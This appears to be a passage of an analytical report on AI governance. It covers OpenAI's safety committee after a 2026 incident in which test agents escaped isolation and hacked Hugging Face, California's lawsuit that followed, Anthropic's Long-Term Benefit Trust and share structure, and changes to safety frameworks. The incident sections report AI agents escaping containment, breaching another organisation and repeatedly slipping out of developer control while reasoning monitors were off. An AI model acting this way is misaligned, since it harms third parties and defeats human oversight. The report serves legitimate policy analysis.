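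### The Hugging Face incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running on its experimental models had escaped from an isolated testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI did not learn that its models were responsible until after Hugging Face had discovered and reported the attack.

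Not For Private Gain, citing OpenAI's own disclosures, reports that staff had already connected suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that stopping them "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed the weakness and resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI's usual system for monitoring its models' reasoning was not running on the tests.

It is not public whether anyone told the committee about these signs. The committee may not have known, may have known and let the tests continue, or may have asked for precautions that did not work. Each possibility would count against the arrangement, but for a different reason. Better reporting would help if nobody told the committee, but not if it knew and did nothing.

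The committee's known interventions all concern releases, and nobody was releasing these models. Its authority also covers development, so it could have required safer testing. But a release is an obvious time for a review because there is a date and a product to approve, whereas engineers make many other decisions without asking a board, such as resuming testing on a Tuesday in July. The part-time directors could have stopped the tests only if someone had recognised the danger and called them.

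OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident. The company also changed some of its practices and paused some training, though the agreement did not require a pause. According to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article relaying a TechCrunch report, Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by early September. The article also describes the committee as having the final decision on releases such as Astra, a new flagship model that OpenAI had released the week before. The committee therefore presumably approved Astra within about six weeks of the disclosure, and the public does not know what conditions it set.

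The incident is only weak evidence that OpenAI's structure works worse than those of other companies. Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious, but one incident at each of a few companies is little evidence of which has the best safety body. OpenAI's incident does show that a committee with unusually strong legal powers did not prevent the kind of failure it exists to prevent.

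### A second independent director

On September 9, 2026, seven weeks after the disclosure, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. Christiano led research at OpenAI on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, and has since advised the US government on testing advanced models. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his appointment met the promise of a second director who serves the nonprofit alone. It came six or seven weeks before the deadline.

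Christiano would be a surprising choice for a company that wanted a quiet committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He also asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard that the committee's unpublished decisions do not yet meet.

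*OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum and says it may be a public relations move. Two of the nonprofit's eleven directors now serve only the nonprofit, so the others can easily outvote them. But a director does not need a majority to ask awkward questions, demand documents or resign in public, and Christiano's reputation would make a resignation damaging to OpenAI.

The appointment is the clearest sign that the agreement had an effect. OpenAI had left the seat empty for more than ten months while adding two directors to both boards, so it might well have kept it empty without its promise to two attorneys general to fill it. The Foundation linked the appointment to those commitments. But the agreement did not require the directors to choose someone with Christiano's views. They could have met the deadline by appointing another bank executive, and the public alarm after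 July probably influenced their choice.

### California investigates and sues

Bonta opened an investigation of the incident in early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying POLITICO's reporting, quotes him as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

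Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI was already supposed to give Bonta's office "timely information about its operations" before their regular meetings. He still needed a subpoena, which suggests that he did not learn enough from the meetings. Officials without such an agreement could also demand documents. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena over the July events too, and in October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, sent demands to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

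On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two state laws in its title. The unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets officials ask a court to end conduct that endangers many people, and lawyers have used it against polluters and opioid makers. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

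Bonta opens the complaint by claiming that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Neither the title nor the introduction mentions the 2025 agreement. He could have brought the same case against a company without a nonprofit, a safety committee or a memorandum.

He probably had good reasons to lead with general law rather than the agreement. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI had kept the terms that are easiest to check, such as the makeup of its boards, and it would have been hard to prove that the committee had done its job badly. The agreement also has no penalties, while the unfair competition law lets a court impose up to $2,500 for each violation. Because OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, the total could be trivial or enormous, depending on how the judge counts violations. The nuisance claim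 also fits the harm better, because the agreement protects OpenAI's mission and the victim in July was another company.

The case rests partly on OpenAI's own policies. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told customers and the public that it tested its models in secure environments under close monitoring, while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and pressed ahead despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. No general law requires a company to follow every policy it writes. But a company that advertises precautions it doesn't take may be deceiving its customers, which an attorney general can punish, so a voluntary promise can become enforceable once the company has made it public.

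If OpenAI loses because it overstated its safeguards, other companies will have a reason to describe theirs vaguely or not at all. The nuisance claim avoids this problem because dangerous testing would endanger the public regardless of what the company had said about it. But it requires Bonta to persuade a court that testing software can be a public nuisance, a much newer idea than punishing false advertising.

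Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) gives this alleged obstruction as much prominence as the hacking.

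The complaint also quotes a sentence about the "meaningful risk" of losing control and presents it as a warning from "current and former employees". The sentence matches Christiano's September statement, so Bonta is suing the nonprofit using the words of a safety committee member who sits on its board. But Christiano was writing about the AI industry as a whole, and had said that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

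OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said that since the incident OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions, and that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. His point about other laboratories is fair with regard to the incident, but it doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI withheld information, on which the two sides contradict each other. Bonta repeated his case in a November 22 newsletter, writing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

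OpenAI's first annual report on its mission was due at the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use the report to explain what the safety committee knew before the Hugging Face attack, when it had delayed models, what staff it had, and whether its powers would survive a stock-market listing. The memorandum requires only that the reports be fully public and demonstrate progress, so OpenAI could comply without mentioning the committee.

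### Who holds which power now

OpenAI cannot cancel the agreement by itself, which is an improvement on a policy the company can rewrite. But the committee's detailed authority comes from an unpublished board resolution and a contract between two bodies with nearly the same directors. Those directors can propose changes to both documents, and the attorneys general would have to decide whether to oppose them.

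The nonprofit's board controls who sits on the committee, and nothing in the memorandum stops the other nine directors from dismissing Kolter or Christiano. The memorandum does require the chair to serve only the nonprofit, and Kolter and Christiano are the only two directors who do. Removing them would therefore be conspicuous, and the board would have to find a replacement from outside the company's board.

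The arrangement is still weakest at gathering information. The committee apparently has no investigators, OpenAI itself missed what its agents were doing, and the first clear warning came from the victim. Bonta still needed subpoenas despite regular meetings, and he says that even those got him little.

A judge can compel OpenAI to keep its promises if an attorney general sues. The committee can order a halt without going to court, which is much faster, since a lawsuit over events in July did not begin until November and could last for years. Neither power stopped the July tests, because the people who could have used them either did not know enough or did not act.

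OpenAI would face no automatic penalty for breaking the agreement. The larger threat comes from laws that apply to every business in California, which may require it to pay penalties, surrender profits and change how it tests models. The timing makes the suit worse for OpenAI, which reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner and would have to describe the case to potential investors.

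## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, from its founding to the stock-market listing

Because OpenAI began as a charity, two state attorneys general gained power over its safety committee. Anthropic began as a for-profit company, so no state official ever had that power over it. Its founders created their own check on commercial pressure, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and announced it in September 2023. The trust can elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, which is a lot of formal power for an internal safety body, but no public official is responsible for enforcing it. That makes it a good test of whether a well-designed internal body can withstand commercial pressure without outside help.

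### How the trust works

The trust owns one Class T share, which pays nothing but carries the right to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic created this class of stock in 2023, at the close of a funding round, because it expected to face decisions with consequences "far beyond Anthropic" and wanted directors who had reason to weigh the public's interests. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, and they fill vacancies among themselves by majority vote.

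Investors therefore have no say in who becomes a trustee, but the founders helped to pick the first ones. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, quotes the law scholar Kevin Frazier, who called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier said the founders' role might preserve the mission or might cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Those first choices still matter because earlier trustees choose all later ones.

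Under the enforcement rule that Morley and colleagues described, only the company and its large shareholders can sue the trustees. This is an odd way to protect the public, because if the trustees neglected the public to please investors, the parties entitled to sue would be the ones that had benefited.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy, which leaves them with choosing directors and giving advice. They must also receive advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's analysis of the company's charter, gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else and the transfer of a majority of the shares.

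A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), goes further and describes the trust as able to block important decisions. That is compatible with the other accounts if the trustees block decisions through directors, which is how loops understands the notice rule, but this process is slow. If the company planned to release a model next week and the trustees thought it was dangerous, they would have no vote on the release. They would have to persuade a majority of the board to stop it, or dismiss the directors who disagreed, find replacements and hope that the new directors acted in time.

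Even the board's role in such a decision is not entirely clear. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement that management defer to the board on whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model.

The board has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Both hold seats that the trust fills. Like OpenAI's committee, it includes part-time directors with other careers. But OpenAI has promised California in writing that its committee can halt a release, and Anthropic has no such agreement with an attorney general.

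### A majority that lasted a month

In 2023 Anthropic said that the trust's power to elect directors would grow in stages and reach a majority of the board within four years, which meant by September 2027. The trustees were slow to fill the board seats they controlled. Their first director, Jay Kreps, joined in 2024, and their second, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, joined in 2025. According to Zinner, the trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026.

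On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Narasimhan and that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board. The trust reached that majority about 17 months before the deadline. But Kingston, a professor of business ethics who has followed the trust, answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust had elected a majority as promised.

The trust lost its majority in May, when Kreps resigned and left it with three of the six occupied seats. His seat was still empty on October 7. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties on the board as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So if the trust's three directors had voted to delay a model and the other three to release it, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have decided.

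The trustees lacked this majority because they hadn't replaced Kreps, not because anyone had taken it away. Finding a director with the right experience, no conflicts and enough time is probably hard, and a gap of several months is not unusual on a corporate board. But during those months Anthropic prepared to list its shares and drew up a new voting share for its founders, a change that may shape the company for decades.

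Zinner adds that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. Without that approval, the trust could fill only three of the seven seats on its own, one short of a majority.

The trust has also had trouble keeping its own seats full. Of the five original trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained when the company listed. Another of the original five, Paul Christiano, now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. By October he was not among the four trustees Lichtenberg (2026) named in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. They were Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard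 physicist Christopher Stubbs. Bernanke had joined in the summer and Stubbs that month. The fifth seat was vacant.

Anthropic tells investors that it intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, among other fields. None of these four became known for work on AI safety, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees do not need to understand a model in detail to choose directors who will ask hard questions about it. But the directors the trust has chosen come from streaming video, pharmaceuticals and government, so the founders and staff they oversee have most of the technical knowledge about what could go wrong.

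### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The company had priced them at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it first suggested (Vonk, 2026, *Anthropic goes public*). The press put the company's value at roughly $1.5 trillion. Anthropic now has five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
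| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

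The general vote decides most shareholder matters, but not the trust's four seats. Popular AI warns against adding the powers of Class T and Class F as if they were percentages of one vote, because they apply to different decisions.

Public investors cannot outvote the founders in a general vote. The founders' share carries 50.1% of the votes and the Class A shares together carry 49.9%, and this split would not change if Anthropic sold more Class A shares. Anthropic warns buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome". Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the company's stock by Zinner's figures, but their Class N shares carry no general vote. If they sell those shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares become Class A and count within the same 49.9%.

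The seven founders control their share through a jointly owned company, which Anthropic calls the Founder LLC, and a majority of them decides how to use it. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. Investors would then decide the outcome. Suppose three founders favour a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A holders back it by 70% to 30%. The founders' 50.1% would also split 70 to 30, and the proposal would pass by that margin.

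The founders' share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Investors would then control the general vote and the three seats it fills. The board would also divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace the whole board at once. The trust's Class T stock has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as their share lasts and the trust to run it afterwards, so the trust may matter much more in twenty years than it does now.

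### Which votes could change or end the trust?

Two documents define the trust's power. The company's charter gives the Class T share its rights, and the trust agreement governs the trustees. Someone could try to strip the trust of its power through either document.

Shareholders can amend the trust by supermajority, a power Anthropic called a failsafe. The company said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power, because by then it would have more experience with the design and the stakes would be higher. According to a source check on the Longterm Wiki (2026), the general threshold rose to 85% of voting power after November 2024. One of two alternative routes had previously required 75%, a figure that then applied only to the founders' own voting shares.

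Raising the threshold for changing the trust from 75% to 85% of shareholder votes lowered the share needed to block a change from just over 25% to just over 15%. Shareholders could still change the trust if enough of them agreed. Fortune (2026) called this power a "kill switch" in its account of the paper by Fried and Reiter, who still judged Anthropic's structure to be better than OpenAI's.

Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026, and loops found nothing in the new version that let other shareholders override the trust. The charter allowed the Class T share to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several other classes. loops therefore assumed that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which neither Anthropic nor the trust had yet published. The trust is apparently also party to an unpublished voting agreement, which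 might restrict whom it can appoint.

The listing brought another charter and new classes of shares. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. This would explain the purpose of the employees' Class E shares. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues, while Popular AI describes them as votes on specified protections.

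The table works through a proposal to cut the trust's seats from four to three. Mowshowitz's summary names the two groups that can overrule the trust but doesn't give the majority each needs, so the example assumes that the proposal needs more than half of the general vote and more than half of the employees' votes. The votes shown are invented.

| Founders' share | Class A shares | General vote in favour | Employees in favour | Trust's seats afterwards |
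|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | All against | 50.1% | 60% | Three |
| For | All for | 100% | 40% | Four |
| Against | All for | 49.9% | 100% | Four |
| No majority among the founders | 70% for | 70% | 60% | Three |

In the first row, as few as four founders and 60% of the employees' votes are enough to outvote every outside shareholder, and the trustees have no vote. In the second, the employees can protect the trust even if the founders and investors join against it. In the last, investors and employees could weaken the trust without the agreement of most founders, if the deadlock rule applies to this kind of vote. A higher threshold for either group would make the trust safer than the table suggests.

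The board might also be an obstacle, because Delaware law ordinarily requires directors to approve a charter amendment before shareholders vote on it. Four directors loyal to the trust could refuse to put one forward. But the trust must have filled all four of its seats for this to work, and for most of 2026 it had not. The protection also might not apply to a change in the trust agreement.

The new design protects the trust from investors much better than the 2023 one did, since they cannot change or remove it while the founders stay united. The remaining danger comes from inside the company. Employees own ordinary shares as well as Class E, so a long delay to an important model could cost them a lot of money. At OpenAI in 2023, staff in that position had no formal vote and still forced the board to back down. Anthropic's staff may act differently, since many joined because they worried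 about AI, and their votes could well protect the trust if the founders lost interest in it. But the founders and staff could together remove the trust if both wanted to move faster than is safe, which is when it is most needed.

### The dispute over whether the trust matters

Critics of the trust point to its record as well as to the override. As far as is publicly known, the trustees have never removed a director or openly opposed a management decision, including the changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. They reportedly encouraged a limited release of Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking. But the founders' letter to investors makes clear that management also favoured a limited release, so this is weak evidence that management listens to the trustees. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms has the same problem. In both cases the executives themselves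 chose the cautious and costly option, so neither case shows whether the trustees could have made them choose it.

Defenders answer that the trust was meant to exercise power by choosing the directors, who supervise the executives and can replace them, not by arguing with management in public. They say a well-chosen board should make open conflict rare. This is a reasonable account of how control over companies usually works, but it also means that the lack of open conflict is weak evidence either way. The best available evidence is the quality of the appointments, which is ambiguous so far. Hastings, Narasimhan and Liddell are experienced and don't depend on Anthropic for their careers, but there is little public evidence about what any of them would do if safety became very expensive.

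The other defence concerns the founders' share. In the prospectus, Anthropic describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), another Reuters report. The argument is that people who started the company out of concern about AI should not have to obey shareholders who want faster growth. The share does achieve that, because even a fund that bought a tenth of the company could not elect a director against the founders' wishes.

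But the share would protect reckless founders just as well. Companies often list with such arrangements for reasons unrelated to safety. Lichtenberg, citing the finance professor Jay Ritter, reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Whether founder control helps safety depends on what the founders want, now and later. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their financial motive but does not remove it. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and would still have about $4 billion after fulfilling the pledge.

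The founders also told investors in their letter that Anthropic might move more slowly than it could to make its systems safer, even if this hurt it competitively. That warning makes it harder for shareholders to complain later that they were misled. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus as a whole points the other way, playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Both readings may be correct, because a company can reserve the right to be cautious without wanting new shareholders to dwell on how often it might do so.

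Anthropic's contractual commitments add to the commercial pressure from shareholders' votes. Zinner puts them at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, which is slightly less than those twelve months of payments. The company expected to net about $117 billion from the listing and a concurrent private share sale, so it could afford a delay for now. But it needs rapid growth to meet commitments of this size, whoever elects its directors.

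Some of the firms Anthropic has to pay are also shareholders. Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom, bought $26 billion of Class N stock in the private sale, and five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. They gave up the vote but have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner points out that these rights don't show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Still, a supplier that can withhold computing capacity has little need of a vote to influence the company, and the trust has no control over that supplier.

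### Who would notice a breach, and who could act?

The trustees depend on Anthropic for most of what they know. The charter entitles them to notice of certain large transactions, but a risky internal test or a hurried safety evaluation need not involve a transaction. The listing helps a little, because Anthropic must now report to investors every quarter and can be punished under American securities law for misleading them. The first risk listed in its prospectus is that its models have behaved in unintended and harmful ways and may do so again. However, public enforcement of securities law is concerned with whether Anthropic tells investors the truth, not whether its models are safe.

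Outsiders cannot remove a trustee by an ordinary vote, but the other trustees can quietly remove one, because each term lasts only a year and a majority can decline to renew it. The trustees must also give the board's nominating and governance committee advance notice of new appointments. Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to be independent of management, but it exempts controlled companies, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. The company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The notice requirement gives the committee no veto, but it means that Amodei, one of the founders, can learn whom the trustees have in mind before the choice is final.

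The rules are hard for investors to change but easier for the founders and employees. loops argued that Anthropic should publish the trust agreement and the voting agreement because the public has an interest in who governs such capable models. There is also a more practical reason to publish them, since secret terms can be weakened without the public knowing.

Since the listing, a shareholder has needed a stake of only $2 million, about 24,000 shares at the offer price, to sue the directors over the public benefit. Such a case would be hard to win. An attorney general could still use the general laws that California has used against OpenAI.

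Executives who defied the trustees would not be fined, but they could lose their jobs if the trustees had filled all four of their board seats and those directors agreed to dismiss them. Anthropic's share structure makes it harder for investors to force the board to reverse a dismissal, as OpenAI's board did, though employees could still threaten to leave.

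## Safety policies that the company can rewrite: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's trustees help choose its directors, but the rules about when to hold back a model are in the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic published this framework, the first of its kind, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Because the frameworks are voluntary, companies can rewrite them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its best-known promise, to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

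### From capability threshold to pause

Under a safety framework, a company first sets a capability threshold, which is a capability that would make a model dangerous. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons. The company then tests new models for that capability. If a model has it, the company must put certain safeguards in place. If those safeguards aren't ready, the company must delay the release or, for the most dangerous capabilities, stop development.

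Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. In May 2025 it first activated level 3 (ASL-3), which includes programs called classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with weapons. ASL-3 also includes security measures against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Most of these steps depend on the company's own judgement. When Anthropic (2026) announced its February 2026 policy, it explained that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but the tests are too crude to show that it is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. When the evidence is this unclear, a company that would have to pause after crossing a threshold has a reason to conclude that it hasn't crossed it.

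The companies also decide who may change the rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the company's safety policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on those changes and on releasing a model. The executives appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can act without them. OpenAI's board can reverse these decisions.

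### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models, or to hold back new ones, if it became able to build them before it could follow the matching safety procedures. The promise always had an exception for what rivals did. Anthropic widened that exception in 2024, and in 2026 it made the promise itself conditional on what rivals did.

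| Version | When Anthropic would pause | How rivals affected the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever the required safeguards were missing | It might loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Whenever the required safeguards were missing | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent ones |
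| 3.0 (February 2026) | Only for "highly capable" models | It must also have a clear lead, or all rivals with such models must have strong safeguards |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.0, though it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases | As in 3.0 |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) defined a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Even for such a model, Anthropic promised to delay in only two situations. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could make that argument, it would wait until its own safeguards were as good as theirs.

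These conditions don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to finish highly capable models, and one rival has strong safeguards while the other has weak ones. Anthropic would have no duty to pause, because it has no clear lead and not every rival is careful. This is roughly when people worried about commercial pressure would most want a pause. Anthropic also concedes that it will often not know whether either condition applies, since its rivals don't publish their plans.

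The old exception was much narrower. It applied if another developer reached a threshold without proper safeguards, and Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little risk. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can reach the threshold first. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers this a real change of position and rejects the defence that it was a natural update to a living document.

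Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic's cuts affect only future safeguards. The company still promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. The largest cut is to security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic used to require this of itself at higher capability levels and now only recommends it to the whole industry.

### What Anthropic offered instead

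The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover all of Anthropic's public models and the riskiest ones it uses internally, estimate the overall risk, and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic must also say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as risky. Few companies in any industry state in writing that a product they sell is dangerous, so these reports could be very informative.

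Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals such as keeping searchable records of all important development work so that AI can check them for suspicious behaviour. The company describes the goals as public targets rather than "hard commitments" and grades its own progress. By April 2026 it had met two of them.

Anthropic must have outside experts review a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge the conclusions. No model met that standard in February 2026, although Anthropic had begun trial reviews. Williams and Freund's main reservation is that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out.

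The trust must also now approve the Risk Report, along with the board, if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals being just as dangerous. This is the closest the trustees come to voting on a model, and it covers the argument Anthropic is most likely to misuse under pressure. But the power exists only in the policy, so the board could remove it after consulting the trustees, without needing their approval.

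The policy required board approval for version 3.0. The directors' votes and the trustees' advice are not public. Directors chosen by the trust did not become a majority until seven weeks later.

### Does it help if only one company pauses?

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the risk to the public depends on what all AI developers do. If one pauses while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the one that paused loses the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

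Suppose four companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year (the numbers are invented). The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. If one company pauses and the other three carry on as before, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%.

The pause would do harm only if it made the other companies more dangerous. In this example, each one's risk would have to rise from 2% to about 2.7% to cancel the benefit. If the company that paused had been twice as careful as the others, with a risk of 1%, a rise to about 2.3% would be enough. The other companies' risk could rise if they rely on its safety research or feel pressure to match its standards. But a pause might also make them safer, because it would show that a leading company took the danger seriously enough to lose money over it. Williams and Freund think a pause might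 have prompted governments to act. Nobody has good evidence about which effect is larger.

The calculation also assumes that the risks are independent, which isn't always true. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon needs only one unguarded model. If a rival has already released one, stronger safeguards at Anthropic may achieve very little. Anthropic's argument is strongest in this case, but the 2024 exception already covered it. When the danger is that a company loses control of its own model, every company that continues adds a separate risk, so a rival's carelessness is a much weaker excuse for continuing.

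Every developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, nobody pauses, even if they would all prefer that everyone did. Anthropic, which has perhaps the most elaborate internal safeguards of any developer, agrees. It writes that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide whether each developer's case for safety is good enough, which would be a form of outside enforcement. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic should then push harder for regulation than it has.

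### Anthropic's other reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic had also expected governments to do more by 2026. It hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but the tests were too ambiguous to persuade anyone, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards it would eventually have needed were probably impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND, for instance, reported that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it preferred to change the policy openly rather than define its higher safety levels loosely enough to pass them.

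The critics complain mostly about what people had been led to believe. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the sceptic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees described the policy as binding. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic benefited from such assurances because they were part of the reason people supported the company or took jobs there. On this view, a promise that a company drops once it looks expensive was never a constraint.

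The timing supports the critics. One of the old thresholds was a model that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have required the company to show in detail how it had made the risk from misaligned models acceptable. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but admitted in its public log of changes that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later it abolished the threshold and kept only a much higher one. However, it had already voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which provided some of what crossing the old threshold would have required.

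But the claim that the policy never constrained Anthropic goes too far. Anthropic credits the policy with making it build the ASL-3 classifiers, and a rule that staff treated as a condition of launching models probably affected their priorities. Anthropic also says it could introduce those safeguards "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". The policy seems to have held while compliance was affordable. Anthropic removed the pause promise when compliance threatened to become very expensive, so the critics are right about the situations that matter most.

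They also disagree about what Anthropic should have done. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still be held accountable for breaking its promise. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance rather than quietly breaking the rule later. Williams and Freund were quite negative at first but became more positive, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They worry more that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

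### Smaller revisions before and after

Anthropic had changed inconvenient requirements before. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and extended the interval between tests to six months. It said frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests.

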